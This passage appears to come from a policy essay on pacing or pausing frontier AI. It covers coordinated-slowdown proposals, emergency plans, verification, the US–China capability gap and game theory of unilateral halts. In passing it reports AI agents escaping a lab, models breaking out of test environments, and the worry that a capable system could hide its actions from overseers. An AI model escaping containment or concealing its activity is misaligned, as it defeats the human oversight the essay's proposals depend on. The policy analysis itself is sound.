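The letter doesn't specify how much slower "pacing" would be, what evidence would justify it, who would decide, or whether China would have to take part from the start. This vagueness probably made it easier to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI signed because he thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as "viemccoy" also signed, but opposes stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause.

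Nate Soares of MIRI objected to the wording clause by clause. For example, the signatories want time to "address emerging risks", which could refer to today's models sometimes breaking out of test environments or to the risk that future models might wipe out humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but thinks it was worth accepting to get so many important people to sign. The signatures are good evidence that many leading AI researchers want governments to prepare, but the letter is too ambiguous to show that they would accept a limit on their own company's work.

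Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Axios reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the letter's language and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Anthropic cited its own research on AI that improves itself. According to Axios, it had become the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause in June. Neither company promised to slow down in its endorsement, and both have since released more capable models.

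Altman also said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. So a company will sometimes stop when its own security has failed, but this is weak evidence that it would stop because the whole field was moving too fast.

In September, five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California appealed to the companies instead. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on all frontier developers to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework," which the companies would negotiate among themselves and third parties could verify. The legislators did not want the framework to replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. The employees had argued almost the reverse, that companies cannot slow down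 until governments help them, and if both groups are right, companies and governments each have a good excuse to wait for the other.

### Wildeford's emergency plan

In *The Scramble* (2026), Wildeford describes what might happen if a President suddenly became extremely worried about superintelligence and summoned the heads of the AI companies to the White House. Wildeford expects the following weeks to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers made the main decisions in thirteen days, with poor information about Soviet intentions. Nobody would have time to negotiate a full treaty or learn how a complicated inspection technology works, so the President would have to act with whatever already existed.

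Wildeford divides the plan into a "scramble" and three later phases, and calls the present period of preparation "Phase 0".

| Stage | Length | What the United States does at home | What it does with other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 0 | Now | Experts prepare monitoring tools and advice for the President | No agreement required |
| Scramble | 2 to 4 weeks | The President decides on a national strategy | It negotiates a first deal with China |
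| Phase 1, the interim deal | About 3 months | Companies sign a charter, and the government may put strict requirements on the largest data centers | The United States and China monitor each other with familiar methods |
| Phase 2, the durable deal | Open-ended | Congress may become involved | Other countries join, and verification matures |
| Phase 3, safe superintelligence | Open-ended | People build it if they want it and know how | The durable deal would have to allow it |

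The main national step is the Pacing Charter, in which the leading American companies would promise the government and one another not to do certain things, and agree on how to verify compliance. Signing would be voluntary, though Wildeford notes that the government could use both rewards and threats to encourage it. Most of the other national steps would rely on executive orders, since Congress might not be involved until Phase 2.

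The companies could keep training and improving their models, but would have to stop before unconstrained recursive self-improvement, which Wildeford considers the most likely route to systems that people can neither understand nor control. This makes the plan much less restrictive at first than the Sanders–Casar bill or MIRI's draft.

The interim deal is the bilateral step. Wildeford thinks the United States could begin alone because it is ahead, and guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to catch up fully if the United States stopped. But Wildeford would not let the United States go far without China or give up too much of its lead. In effect, the American restrictions would soon depend on China's participation, although the plan does not specify when they would lapse if China refused.

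Both governments would check the interim deal with spies, satellites, export records and inspections. Wildeford thinks this could work because probably only a few data centers are large enough for the training runs that matter. Even in a crude inspection, an inspector could check whether a site has the fast network connections that thousands of chips need to train one large model together, without seeing any code or model weights. These checks would not stop researchers from using the same chips for smaller experiments, some of which might lead to better training methods.

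Rough checks are more tolerable for three months than for ten years, because a cheater would have little time to get ahead. But the deal might well have to last longer. Wildeford wants a crash program on verification during Phase 1, modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop COVID vaccines. This would speed up the work a lot, but MIRI's researchers think secure monitoring features for chips may take at least two years to develop. If they do, the two governments would have to extend the interim deal several times or base the durable one on something simpler.

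Wildeford acknowledges that much remains unsettled. The essay lists many questions the President might ask, such as what China would get in return, what would happen if the deal collapsed, and who would decide when companies could resume. The last question is especially hard because some people would profit from resuming and others from never doing so. Wildeford recommends that experts draft answers now in a memo for the emergency meeting.

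### The June 2026 export order

The Trump administration has shown how quickly it can act against an AI company. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic disabled its two newest models for every customer that evening. The order barred even foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff from using them.

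Officials did not explain their security concern in the letter. Anthropic understood that they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the weakness narrow and said other public models could do what the demonstration showed.

After two weeks of talks, the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In return, Anthropic had agreed to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed (Cyber Security News, 2026).

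The episode supports Wildeford's assumption that a President would not have to wait for Congress. It also makes the voluntary charter look more realistic, because every American developer now knows the Commerce Department can take its best product off the market in an evening. According to Nolan, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 that summer after officials found it had similar capabilities.

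However, the interim deal would have to stop companies from training new models, and export controls are poorly suited to that. The clause about foreign employees came closest to doing so. A similar order covering unfinished models could disrupt a company's research by keeping many of its scientists away from them, but American citizens could keep working on them. Wildeford does not identify the legal power a President would use to limit training directly, which lawyers could work out before an emergency.

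Acting quickly also had drawbacks. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts, but said this order met none of those conditions. It also argued that applying the same standard to every frontier developer would essentially stop all their new releases. Officials needed 18 days to resolve a dispute with one American company that wanted to cooperate. Under Wildeford's plan, they would have about as long to get all the leading companies to comply and make a first deal with China.

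### Thresholds for automated research

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, responded to the employees' letter with 23 recommendations. IFP finds the term "pacing" too vague and proposes a more precise definition. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, defenses against AI misuse, or running existing models and finding new uses for them.

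This is much milder than a halt. IFP says AI might still improve much faster under its version of pacing than it does today. It wants to keep models from making a leap in hacking ability every day or week, which would leave defenders no time to respond. It also worries that unprepared politicians would react to a crisis with crude measures, and gives the proposed ban on new data centers as an example.

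The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, would write the thresholds. It would consult American and foreign companies and set out in advance what should happen when a model reaches a given level of ability or risk, including how closely people must supervise automated research. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it place staff inside AI companies. IFP does not think that current automation justifies slowing down. It thinks the guidelines would be useful mainly because they would make officials and companies plan together for a sudden leap.

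The thresholds would be difficult to write because experts disagree about how much automation speeds up progress. According to IFP, as of August 2026, Anthropic's measurements suggested that its recent models had started a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no speed-up. Officials deciding that month whether AI was accelerating could have defended either answer. A threshold based on the work itself, such as how many experiments run without human review, would be easier to apply. But officials would need information that companies mostly do not have to disclose, which is why IFP puts transparency first among its recommendations.

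### What to build before a crisis

Everyone who favors this approach wants better verification, but IFP and Wildeford disagree about which kind to work on now. IFP would set up a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to develop new verification technology. One option is to attach power meters to a data center's equipment and infer from the readings what kind of work the chips are doing. Another is to rerun a small sample of the computations and compare the results. A trusted AI system could also inspect secret files, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then erase its memory.

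IFP would test these ideas in a competition. Each team would run real AI work on its own small cluster of chips and make mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams could win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. This seems like a good way to find weaknesses before a foreign intelligence service does. The consortium would also build a complete data center that outsiders could verify.

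Wildeford thinks much of this can wait. Fewer than 100 people now work full-time on verifying frontier AI, but Wildeford would not be surprised if that number grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold once a President took charge, with far more money and help from better AI. Wildeford therefore thinks today's few experts should work on tools that officials could use and trust in the first weeks, such as satellite and heat monitoring, inspection procedures, and records of where chips have gone. Wildeford wants philanthropists to offer prizes for these tools and recruit people with experience in intelligence, arms control and crisis management.

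This is probably right about the first weeks, but it may be too optimistic about the months after them. More staff can speed up the design of a device, but manufacturing it, installing it and having hostile experts try to break it still take time. The choice of tools also affects what governments can agree to. IFP warns that without better verification, pacing could turn into "a euphemism for pausing", because inspectors with crude tools can more easily confirm that a data center is shut than that it is doing only permitted work. An advocate of a halt would not mind this, but anyone who wants a selective slowdown has good reason to start on the harder technology now.

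The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because IFP accepts that a deal might come before the new technology is ready and that intelligence agencies would then have to do much of the checking. It wants those agencies to start looking for large foreign data centers immediately, since an agreement to inspect known sites would achieve little if other large ones remained unknown.

### Talking to China before the emergency

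IFP would also start work with Beijing before there is an agreement to sign. The Trump administration had a dialogue with China on AI risk planned for September 2026, and IFP recommended using it to develop matching guidelines on automated research, building on the safety commitments that American and Chinese companies signed in Seoul in 2024. IFP also recommended discussing which verification methods each government would accept, and whether the governments or a third party should do the checking. Other countries' AI institutes would work on the same problems, partly because American and Chinese developers both use chips in third countries.

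None of this would commit either country to slow down, but it could save a lot of time in an emergency. If negotiators have only two to four weeks, they can't spend the first week explaining basic concepts to each other, such as what a training run is.

IFP also recommends tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, which could make the talks harder. It estimates that these controls could raise the American advantage in computing power over China from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold. A larger lead would give the United States more time to deal with dangers at home and more leverage in negotiations, but it would also give China more reason to suspect that the United States wanted an agreement mainly to lock in that lead. The effect on the talks would depend partly on whether Washington offered to relax the controls in return for a deal, which IFP does not propose.

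### The danger of waiting

Supporters of an immediate halt object that a crisis may convince a President too late. The agents that escaped from OpenAI in July did limited damage, and people noticed. A more capable system might hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it, or a company might automate its research without any event dramatic enough to get the White House's attention. The plan depends on a warning and enough time to act on it, and nobody can guarantee either.

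Waiting also makes the eventual stop harder, as Scher and colleagues argue, and stopping now is simpler than agreeing to stop later at just the right moment. Wildeford's own list of questions for the President includes how anyone would know that the condition for stopping had been met. If companies have to stop just before AI can improve itself, recognizing that point a few months late could make the plan useless. METR's estimate in November that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests that the evidence can arrive well after the change has begun.

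Some experts think AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilization, and others think the chance is 90% or more. Soares says that if engineers disagreed this way about a bridge collapsing, officials would close it immediately. The comparison is fair about the size of the risk but less helpful about what to do, because a mayor can close a bridge without considering whether a rival city will keep its own open.

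Wildeford says in a footnote that the main reason not to pause now is that "there is no political will for this". Wildeford is also glad that the world did not pause between 2022 and 2025, because AI brought real benefits in those years and researchers gained experience with frontier systems that may help them align future ones. But Wildeford thinks the time for a pause is getting close, and that the risks of further development will soon outweigh what people learn from it.

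The argument about past benefits is reasonable, but it does little to justify another year of development, as Wildeford more or less concedes. It is also debatable how much of the useful safety research needed the largest models, since academics did much of it on smaller ones. The point about political will is stronger, because Trump opposes international control of AI and can veto a ban, so a plan that requires an immediate halt has almost no chance in Washington now.

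Wildeford's plan also needs political will, since nothing beyond Phase 0 happens unless a President becomes convinced of the danger. Its advantage is that much of the preparation doesn't need it. A foundation can fund prizes, and a few experts can write the memo for the emergency meeting, without anyone's permission. The prizes and memo would be just as useful to a government that wanted a permanent halt, so halt advocates have little reason to oppose them.

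They do have reason to worry about how companies use the idea. A company can truthfully say that it supports preparing the means to slow down, and keep training larger models while others develop those means. Agreeing in advance on what would trigger a slowdown would make this harder, because outsiders could point out when the trigger had been met. The employees' letter has no such trigger, and IFP would leave it to CAISI. Wildeford's trigger is the start of recursive self-improvement, which the companies would see first.

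## How much time a halt by one country would buy

If the United States stopped and China carried on, the halt would hold back the most advanced AI only for as long as a Chinese company took to reach the point where the Americans had stopped. Estimates of this lead time run from a few weeks to more than a year, partly because they measure different things.

### How far behind China is

Most published figures describe the current gap, which is easier to measure than the lead time. An evaluator takes a Chinese model's score and looks up when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI did this for models released from 2023 through 2025, using an index that combines many tests. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

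Other evaluators compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The gap between them is a fairly good proxy for China's lag because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it overstates that lag if a Chinese company has a better model that it keeps private. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* both give figures for hacking ability alone.

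| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | November 2025 | Time until the nearest Chinese company caught up with a paused United States | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | Gap between the best Chinese and American models on many tests | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, partly on unpublished tests | About 8 |
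| UK AISI | July 2026 | Gap for leading open-weight models in hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Wildeford | 2026 | Current gap between China and the American frontier | About 6 |
| Wildeford | 2026 | Chinese lag behind models like Anthropic's Mythos, given China's slower supply of chips | 8 to 10 |
| Wildeford | 2026 | Time for China to catch up fully after an American stop | 10 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Gap for the best open-weight model in hacking | 6 to 7 |
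| Raschka | December 2026 | Gap for the best open-weight model on a general index | About 3 |

Only the Scher figure and Wildeford's last figure are about what would happen after a halt, and Scher and colleagues assume that China would keep its present pace.

The gap seemed to shrink suddenly in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Kimi K3*, in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, put the gap at three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind on the day its weights came out. Some analysts thought the gap could fall to weeks, according to Shen (2026), *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, but that was too strong.

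Kimi K3 was further behind the best American models in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), evaluators tested the model on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software, and it never managed to run code of its choosing on the target. The best American models did so on 20 of the flaws, on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

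Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about two months behind, not eight. It scored 97% on a public set of competition math problems, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% on a programming test that CAISI had never published. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the questions sometimes end up in the training data by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones.

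Raschka's figure also depends on the date it is measured. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4 and 93 days on December 3, though the model had not changed. On this measure, the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a single reading can easily be off by a month or more. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

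Percentage gaps in performance are even less useful for estimating how much time a halt would buy, because there is no fixed rate for converting them into months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 8% below the best American model and three months behind it.

Dangerous skills and tests that developers could not prepare for matter most when planning a halt, and on those a gap of six to eight months seems a better guess than three. The trend is unclear. UK AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so China has since gained ground there. But *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might drop up to nine months behind.

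### What a follower loses when the leader stops

Wildeford estimates that a halt would buy more time than the current gap because following is easier than leading. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers three ways developers with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, as several Chinese companies have, might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models. Copying and training on output both work better when the leaders keep advancing.

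Training on a stronger model's output is known as distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that, in the original technical sense, the student model also learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible answers, which American companies do not show their customers. A Chinese company can still collect large numbers of answers and train on those. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) are enough to distill the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller one, and Epoch AI says the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

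Epoch AI guesses, on what it admits is patchy evidence, that distillation can cut the computing power needed several-fold. That would reduce a tenfold disadvantage but not eliminate it. Small distilled models also retain some abilities better than others. The smallest distilled version of R1 scored 84% on a mathematics test, against 97% for R1 itself, but only 34% against 72% on difficult science questions. A company that wants a strong reasoning model probably still has to do a lot of its own training by trial and error.

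The two sides disagree about how much of China's progress this explains. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in export controls and distilling American models on a large scale. It has accused three of its competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, attributes the narrowing gap to DeepSeek's advances and the growing number of other Chinese developers who match them. Lambert's account of Kimi K3 is closer to China Daily's, since it credits Moonshot with scaling up known ingredients such as data, algorithms and tools.

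Copying methods is harder to trace. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, using limited public information. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Knowing that something can be done helps a great deal, and after an American halt, Chinese researchers would get no more hints of that kind.

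However, neither loss would be immediate. The papers would still be public, and the most advanced American models would still be better than the Chinese ones for most of the catch-up period. If American companies kept selling access to them, Chinese companies could keep distilling them until they had nearly caught up. Whether distillation would end with the halt, as Wildeford assumes, depends on how Washington wrote the rules. A ban on possessing advanced models, like the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, would end it quickly, but a ban on new training alone would not.

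### Chips and smuggling

A shortage of chips already limits Chinese AI companies, whether or not the United States halts. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it did not have enough computing capacity. The shortage also affects research, because AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments rather than final training runs. Tang Jie of the Chinese company Zhipu AI, quoted by Epoch AI, said that the gap with the United States might be widening.

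Smuggling makes the shortage less severe. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. It also speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, a very large American model from July 2025, took 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. All the smuggled chips working together at half their peak speed could do that in under three weeks. They belong to many owners and are often busy running existing models, so in practice nobody could gather them all for one run. But a Chinese company, or a government that wanted to help one, would need only a fraction of them to train a model of that size in a few months.

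The chips already in China are probably enough to reach the current American frontier, but their scarcity slows the work, mainly because researchers can try fewer ideas.

### Working out the lead time

Suppose the gap is L months and that before the halt, the follower was advancing as fast as the leader. If the follower then slows to a fraction s of its earlier pace, it needs L/s months to catch up. With a gap of 8 months and s = 0.7, that is about 11 months. The answer changes a good deal with s:

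| Current gap (L) | s = 1.5 | s = 1 | s = 0.7 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 months | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 24 |
| 8 months | 5 | 8 | 11 | 16 | 32 |

Scher and colleagues' six-month figure corresponds to s = 1. Comparing Wildeford's 8 to 10 months before a halt with the 10 to 14 months after it gives an s of about 0.7 to 0.8. Nobody has measured s, because no leader in frontier AI has stopped. For a national ban to buy two years, China would have to lose at least two-thirds of its speed, and the evidence on distillation and copying doesn't support a loss that large.

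The pace would probably also fall over time. Chinese companies might cover the first four months of an eight-month gap at full speed, while they still had better American models to learn from, and the last four at half speed. That would take 4 + 8 = 12 months, about the same as a steady pace of s = 0.7.

It is also possible that the follower was already gaining on the leader. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's measurements of how long a task a model can complete, and finds open-weight models 4.4 months behind. But the task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, the open models would cover the gap in about three months if the closed ones stopped. A 30% slowdown would only bring them back to the leader's old pace, and the halt would then buy 4.4 months. (Trends fitted to a few models are fragile, and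 Mozilla has its own reasons to like open AI.)

### Where the work would go

An American halt could also speed up AI development in other countries, because the researchers, money and chips that now serve American companies would become available there.

Researchers would be the hardest resource for the United States to keep. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI thinks higher pay is part of the reason. People early in their careers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. If frontier research became illegal in the United States, those salaries would no longer keep researchers there. Those who left would take detailed knowledge of American companies' unpublished methods, which is more useful to a developer trying to catch up than training on the answers of American models.

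Researchers leaving the United States could also go to countries other than China. A team that moved from California to London or Abu Dhabi would keep almost all its knowledge, so it would be nearly level with the halted American companies in everything except chips. A few hundred such people with a rich sponsor might pass the American stopping point before any Chinese company did. Matching bans in other countries would help prevent this.

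Investment could also move abroad. American companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure, and after a halt, some of that money would have no use at home. The US government already restricts American investment in some Chinese AI companies, but investors could legally fund projects in friendly countries.

Foreign companies could use American computing power without moving a chip, because they can rent it over the internet. A well-written ban would stop foreign customers from training in American data centers, but it would also have to cover data centers that American companies own abroad. A halt would also remove much of the demand from Nvidia's largest customers, so Nvidia would have more new chips to sell elsewhere and would lobby for permission to sell them.

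Export controls are the obvious remedy, and the data-center moratorium bill includes strict ones for this reason. They work best on chips, because few companies make chips. The government can also restrict who has access to a model, as it did with Anthropic's in June. It is much harder to stop an engineer from taking a job in another country. The 2022 controls limit what Americans may do for advanced Chinese chip factories, and Congress could write a similar rule for AI companies. But it would be hard to apply that rule to Chinese citizens who went home.

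The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that export controls on chips have failed even at their present task. DeepSeek built strong models despite them, China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals, and the hostility has blocked cooperation on AI safety. DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how good its models would have been with ten times as many chips. The hostility is a real difficulty for a government that halts in the hope of a treaty, because the measures that prevent leakage would annoy the country it wants to persuade.

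New controls also work slowly, because they affect chips that China has not yet received, and a company that is six months behind will mostly use chips it already has to catch up. Epoch AI thinks export controls and the difficulty of making good chips in China will probably keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, though the longer run is harder to predict. Tighter controls would therefore do little to extend the lead time and would have more effect after it runs out.

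### Catching up is not the same as reaching superintelligence

A Chinese company that caught up with the frozen American frontier would have a model about as good as today's best. Scher and colleagues do not claim to know how far today's best models are from ASI. If they are far from it, a halt buys more time than the American lead.

Suppose a dangerous system is D months of American progress beyond the point where the United States stops. The follower is L months behind the United States and advances at s times the American pace before the halt. Without a halt, the system arrives in D months. With a halt, the follower has to cover L + D months of progress, so the system arrives after (L + D)/s months. If L = 8, D = 24 and s = 0.7, that is about 46 months instead of 24, a delay of about 22 months. If the follower doesn't slow down (s = 1), the delay is 8 months however large D is.

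In this second stretch, s would probably be lower. Chinese companies would then be the leaders, with nobody to copy or distill from, and they would still have far fewer chips than the Americans had. They would also have to make the major discoveries themselves, and most of those so far, such as the transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI.

But s might also rise. If researchers and chips leaked out fast enough to make the follower more than a third faster, the dangerous system in this example would arrive sooner than without the halt. That is unlikely if the controls on chips hold. A more serious worry is that progress may stop being steady. Once AI does most AI research, a company might make two years' progress in a few months, and the delay would shrink accordingly. Epoch AI expects such gains to go mostly to the companies with the most computing power, so this would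 at least happen later in China than it would in the United States.

If the danger is close, D is small and these refinements make little difference. With L = 8, s = 0.7 and D = 3, the delay is about 13 months, little more than the lead time. A national halt would therefore buy the least extra time when the danger is close, which is the situation its supporters worry about most.

### What each side concludes

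Scher and colleagues treat their six-month figure as a reason for a joint halt. A country that halts alone uses up its lead, which leaves it with less to offer in negotiations and less room to slow down later, when its researchers might know better what to do with the time. Critics such as ITIF add that China would then be ahead. Wildeford would use a little of the lead at the start, to help get a deal started, and keep the rest.

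Supporters of an American ban can accept every figure in the first table and still conclude that a ban is worthwhile. Eleven months in which nobody trains a system more capable than today's is a long time in this industry, and a government could use it to register chips, test inspection methods and talk to Beijing. The American lead is also worth less than its defenders suggest. If it is only six or eight months, an American company that found its next model dangerous could delay it only that long before being overtaken, so the United States would have little time for caution even without a ban.

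A smaller gap weakens both positions. With a three-month lead, the United States would gain very little time by halting, but it would also give up very little. Its loss would then depend less on the size of the gap than on what China did after closing it. If China raced ahead, the United States would fall further and further behind, but if China was willing to stop at the same point, even three months might have been enough.

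## Whether a first halt should depend on others halting

Whether China would stop at the same point depends partly on what it expects the United States to do next. A government can promise to halt and stay halted whatever happens, or it can make a conditional commitment, which binds it to halt only if named others halt too. The Sanders–Casar ban is unconditional, while MIRI's draft binds neither country until both have joined.

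### A game between two states

A simple game shows when the difference matters. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Two states each choose to race or to halt. If both race, catastrophe follows with probability p. If only one races, the probability is q, which is lower. A catastrophe costs each state C, wherever it starts. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone gains W, and the state it leaves behind loses D. All other outcomes are worth 0. One state's expected result is then:

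| Its own choice | The other state halts | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 0 | −qC − (1−q)D |
| Race | (1−q)W − qC | −pC |

If the other state halts, halting is better when qC > (1−q)W, meaning the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds the expected gain from winning. If the other state races, halting is better when qC + (1−q)D < pC, or equivalently (p−q)C > (1−q)D. In that case, the expected loss from the extra risk of catastrophe that a second racer adds must exceed the expected loss from being left behind.

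With C = 100 and W = D = 20, small changes in the probabilities change the answer completely:

| p | q | If the other halts | If the other races | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 20 > 16, so halt | 20 > 16, so halt | Halt regardless |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 20 > 16, so halt | 5 < 16, so race | Halt only if the other does |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 10 < 18, so race | 5 < 18, so race | Race regardless |

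A government doesn't need others to promise to halt if halting is its best policy whatever they do. It would lose 36 by halting alone and 40 by joining the race.

When each state does best by racing whatever the other does, the game is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. Each state loses 15 if both race and nothing if both halt, but a state that halts alone loses 28 while its rival gains 8. A country that halts unconditionally would therefore lose 28 instead of 15, because its rival would still do better by racing.

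The middle row is close to MIRI's view of the incentives. Both states would be content to halt together, but if each expects the other to race, both will. Going first can solve this if the other state has the same numbers and can see that the halt is real. If the other state doesn't follow, the first mover loses 36 instead of the 25 it would lose if both raced. Going first is therefore worthwhile if the other state is more than about 31% likely to follow.

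So the dispute about sequence is partly about these numbers. ITIF considers many of the worst risks speculative and the American lead valuable, which points to racing whatever others do. Someone who thinks extinction is 25 times as bad as falling behind, rather than five times (C = 500), should halt whatever others do in all three rows.

People who are equally afraid can also disagree about halting alone, because its value depends on p−q, not p. If almost anyone who builds superintelligence will lose control of it, q is nearly as high as p, and one country's halt achieves little unless others join. This may be one reason MIRI, among the most pessimistic organizations, wants a joint halt. If a national halt gives researchers a year or two and they use it well, q could be much lower than p, and the case for going first is stronger.

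Unlike the states in this game, real governments can slow down gradually, change their minds, or race in secret. Only the United States has a lead it could give up, so its numbers would differ from China's. The game also omits third countries and the benefits of AI that both countries would enjoy if they raced and were lucky. Perhaps most importantly, it assumes that each state knows the other's numbers and that one state's halt cannot change what the other believes about the danger.

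### When a good example backfires

Economists have studied the same problem for pollution. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) considers two countries, one of which cuts its emissions by more than its own interest requires, perhaps to set a good example. Both benefit from the total cut, but each further cut is worth less than the one before, so when one country cuts more, the other cuts its emissions by less.

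Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, restates the model and shows that the other country responds by cutting less, which offsets part of the first country's cut but never all of it. For example, if the benefit of further cuts falls as fast as their cost rises, the response offsets half, so a unilateral cut of 10 million tons lowers the total by only 5 million.

In Hoel's worst case, total emissions rise, which can happen if the countries later bargain over a joint agreement. A country already committed to cutting emissions can no longer threaten to pollute if the talks fail, so the other country needs a deal less and can hold out for a weaker one. Hoel concluded that environmentalists might be unwise to push their own government to cut alone. An American government that had already halted would have the same problem negotiating with Beijing, because it would have given away the main thing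 it could offer.

The comparison with AI holds best if the danger comes mainly from the race itself. With p = 0.4, q = 0.1 and the other values unchanged, each state would halt if the other raced (30 > 18) but race if the other halted (10 < 18). Each would then want the other to halt first, and an unconditional American halt would make it safe enough for China to continue. People who blame the danger on companies cutting corners to beat each other come close to assuming that the race is the main problem, because a Chinese developer with no American rival could take its time. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence at any speed, an American halt would not make it safe enough for China to continue.

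### Why others might follow

Later work is less pessimistic. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues (2018), in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, note that unilateral efforts on climate are becoming more common despite the worry about free riders, and they analyze how other countries might respond by cutting emissions more or by cutting them less. According to Schwerhoff (2013), other nations may follow a leader out of fairness, because they treat its action as information about how much the goal is worth, or because they can copy policies and technologies it has paid to develop. A leading group can also grow as new members join in successive rounds.

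The point about copying carries over to AI quite well. A country that halted first would have to write workable definitions, register its chips and train inspectors, and other governments could copy this work. Fairness seems a weaker reason for a rival to follow, especially one that suspects the leader of wanting to preserve its advantage.

The strongest reason to halt first is probably that it gives other countries information about the danger. In Brandt's (2013) model, a credible unilateral cut shows that the country making it expects high damage from pollution, so others cut more too and total emissions fall, the opposite of Hoel's result. American officials can learn things about unreleased American models that Chinese officials cannot. Closing America's most valuable research programs would make a warning from Washington more believable, because the United States would sacrifice a lot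 if it were only trying to trick China into slowing down. Since Chinese companies use similar methods, a danger in American systems would probably appear in theirs.

The reason for the halt would affect how much Beijing learned from it. If Congress stopped AI development because of electricity bills and lost jobs, Chinese leaders could attribute the halt to American domestic politics. They would find it much more persuasive if the United States halted after a specific discovery and shared the evidence.

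Brandt (2003) warns that the country that goes first tends to be the one that expects the strongest response from others, so it has probably overestimated that response, just as the winner of an auction has often paid too much. Suppose a government halts because it puts the chance that China will follow at 40%, while most other observers put it at 20%. If the others are right, the chance is below the 31% needed in the middle row of the game.

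Some evidence from AI companies suggests that good examples spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He reports that, almost without fail, other companies then became much more interested in that practice. But Amodei heads the company that set the example, and a practice that attracts staff, unlike a halt, brings a company enough benefit to make up for the burden of adopting it.

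### What a condition adds

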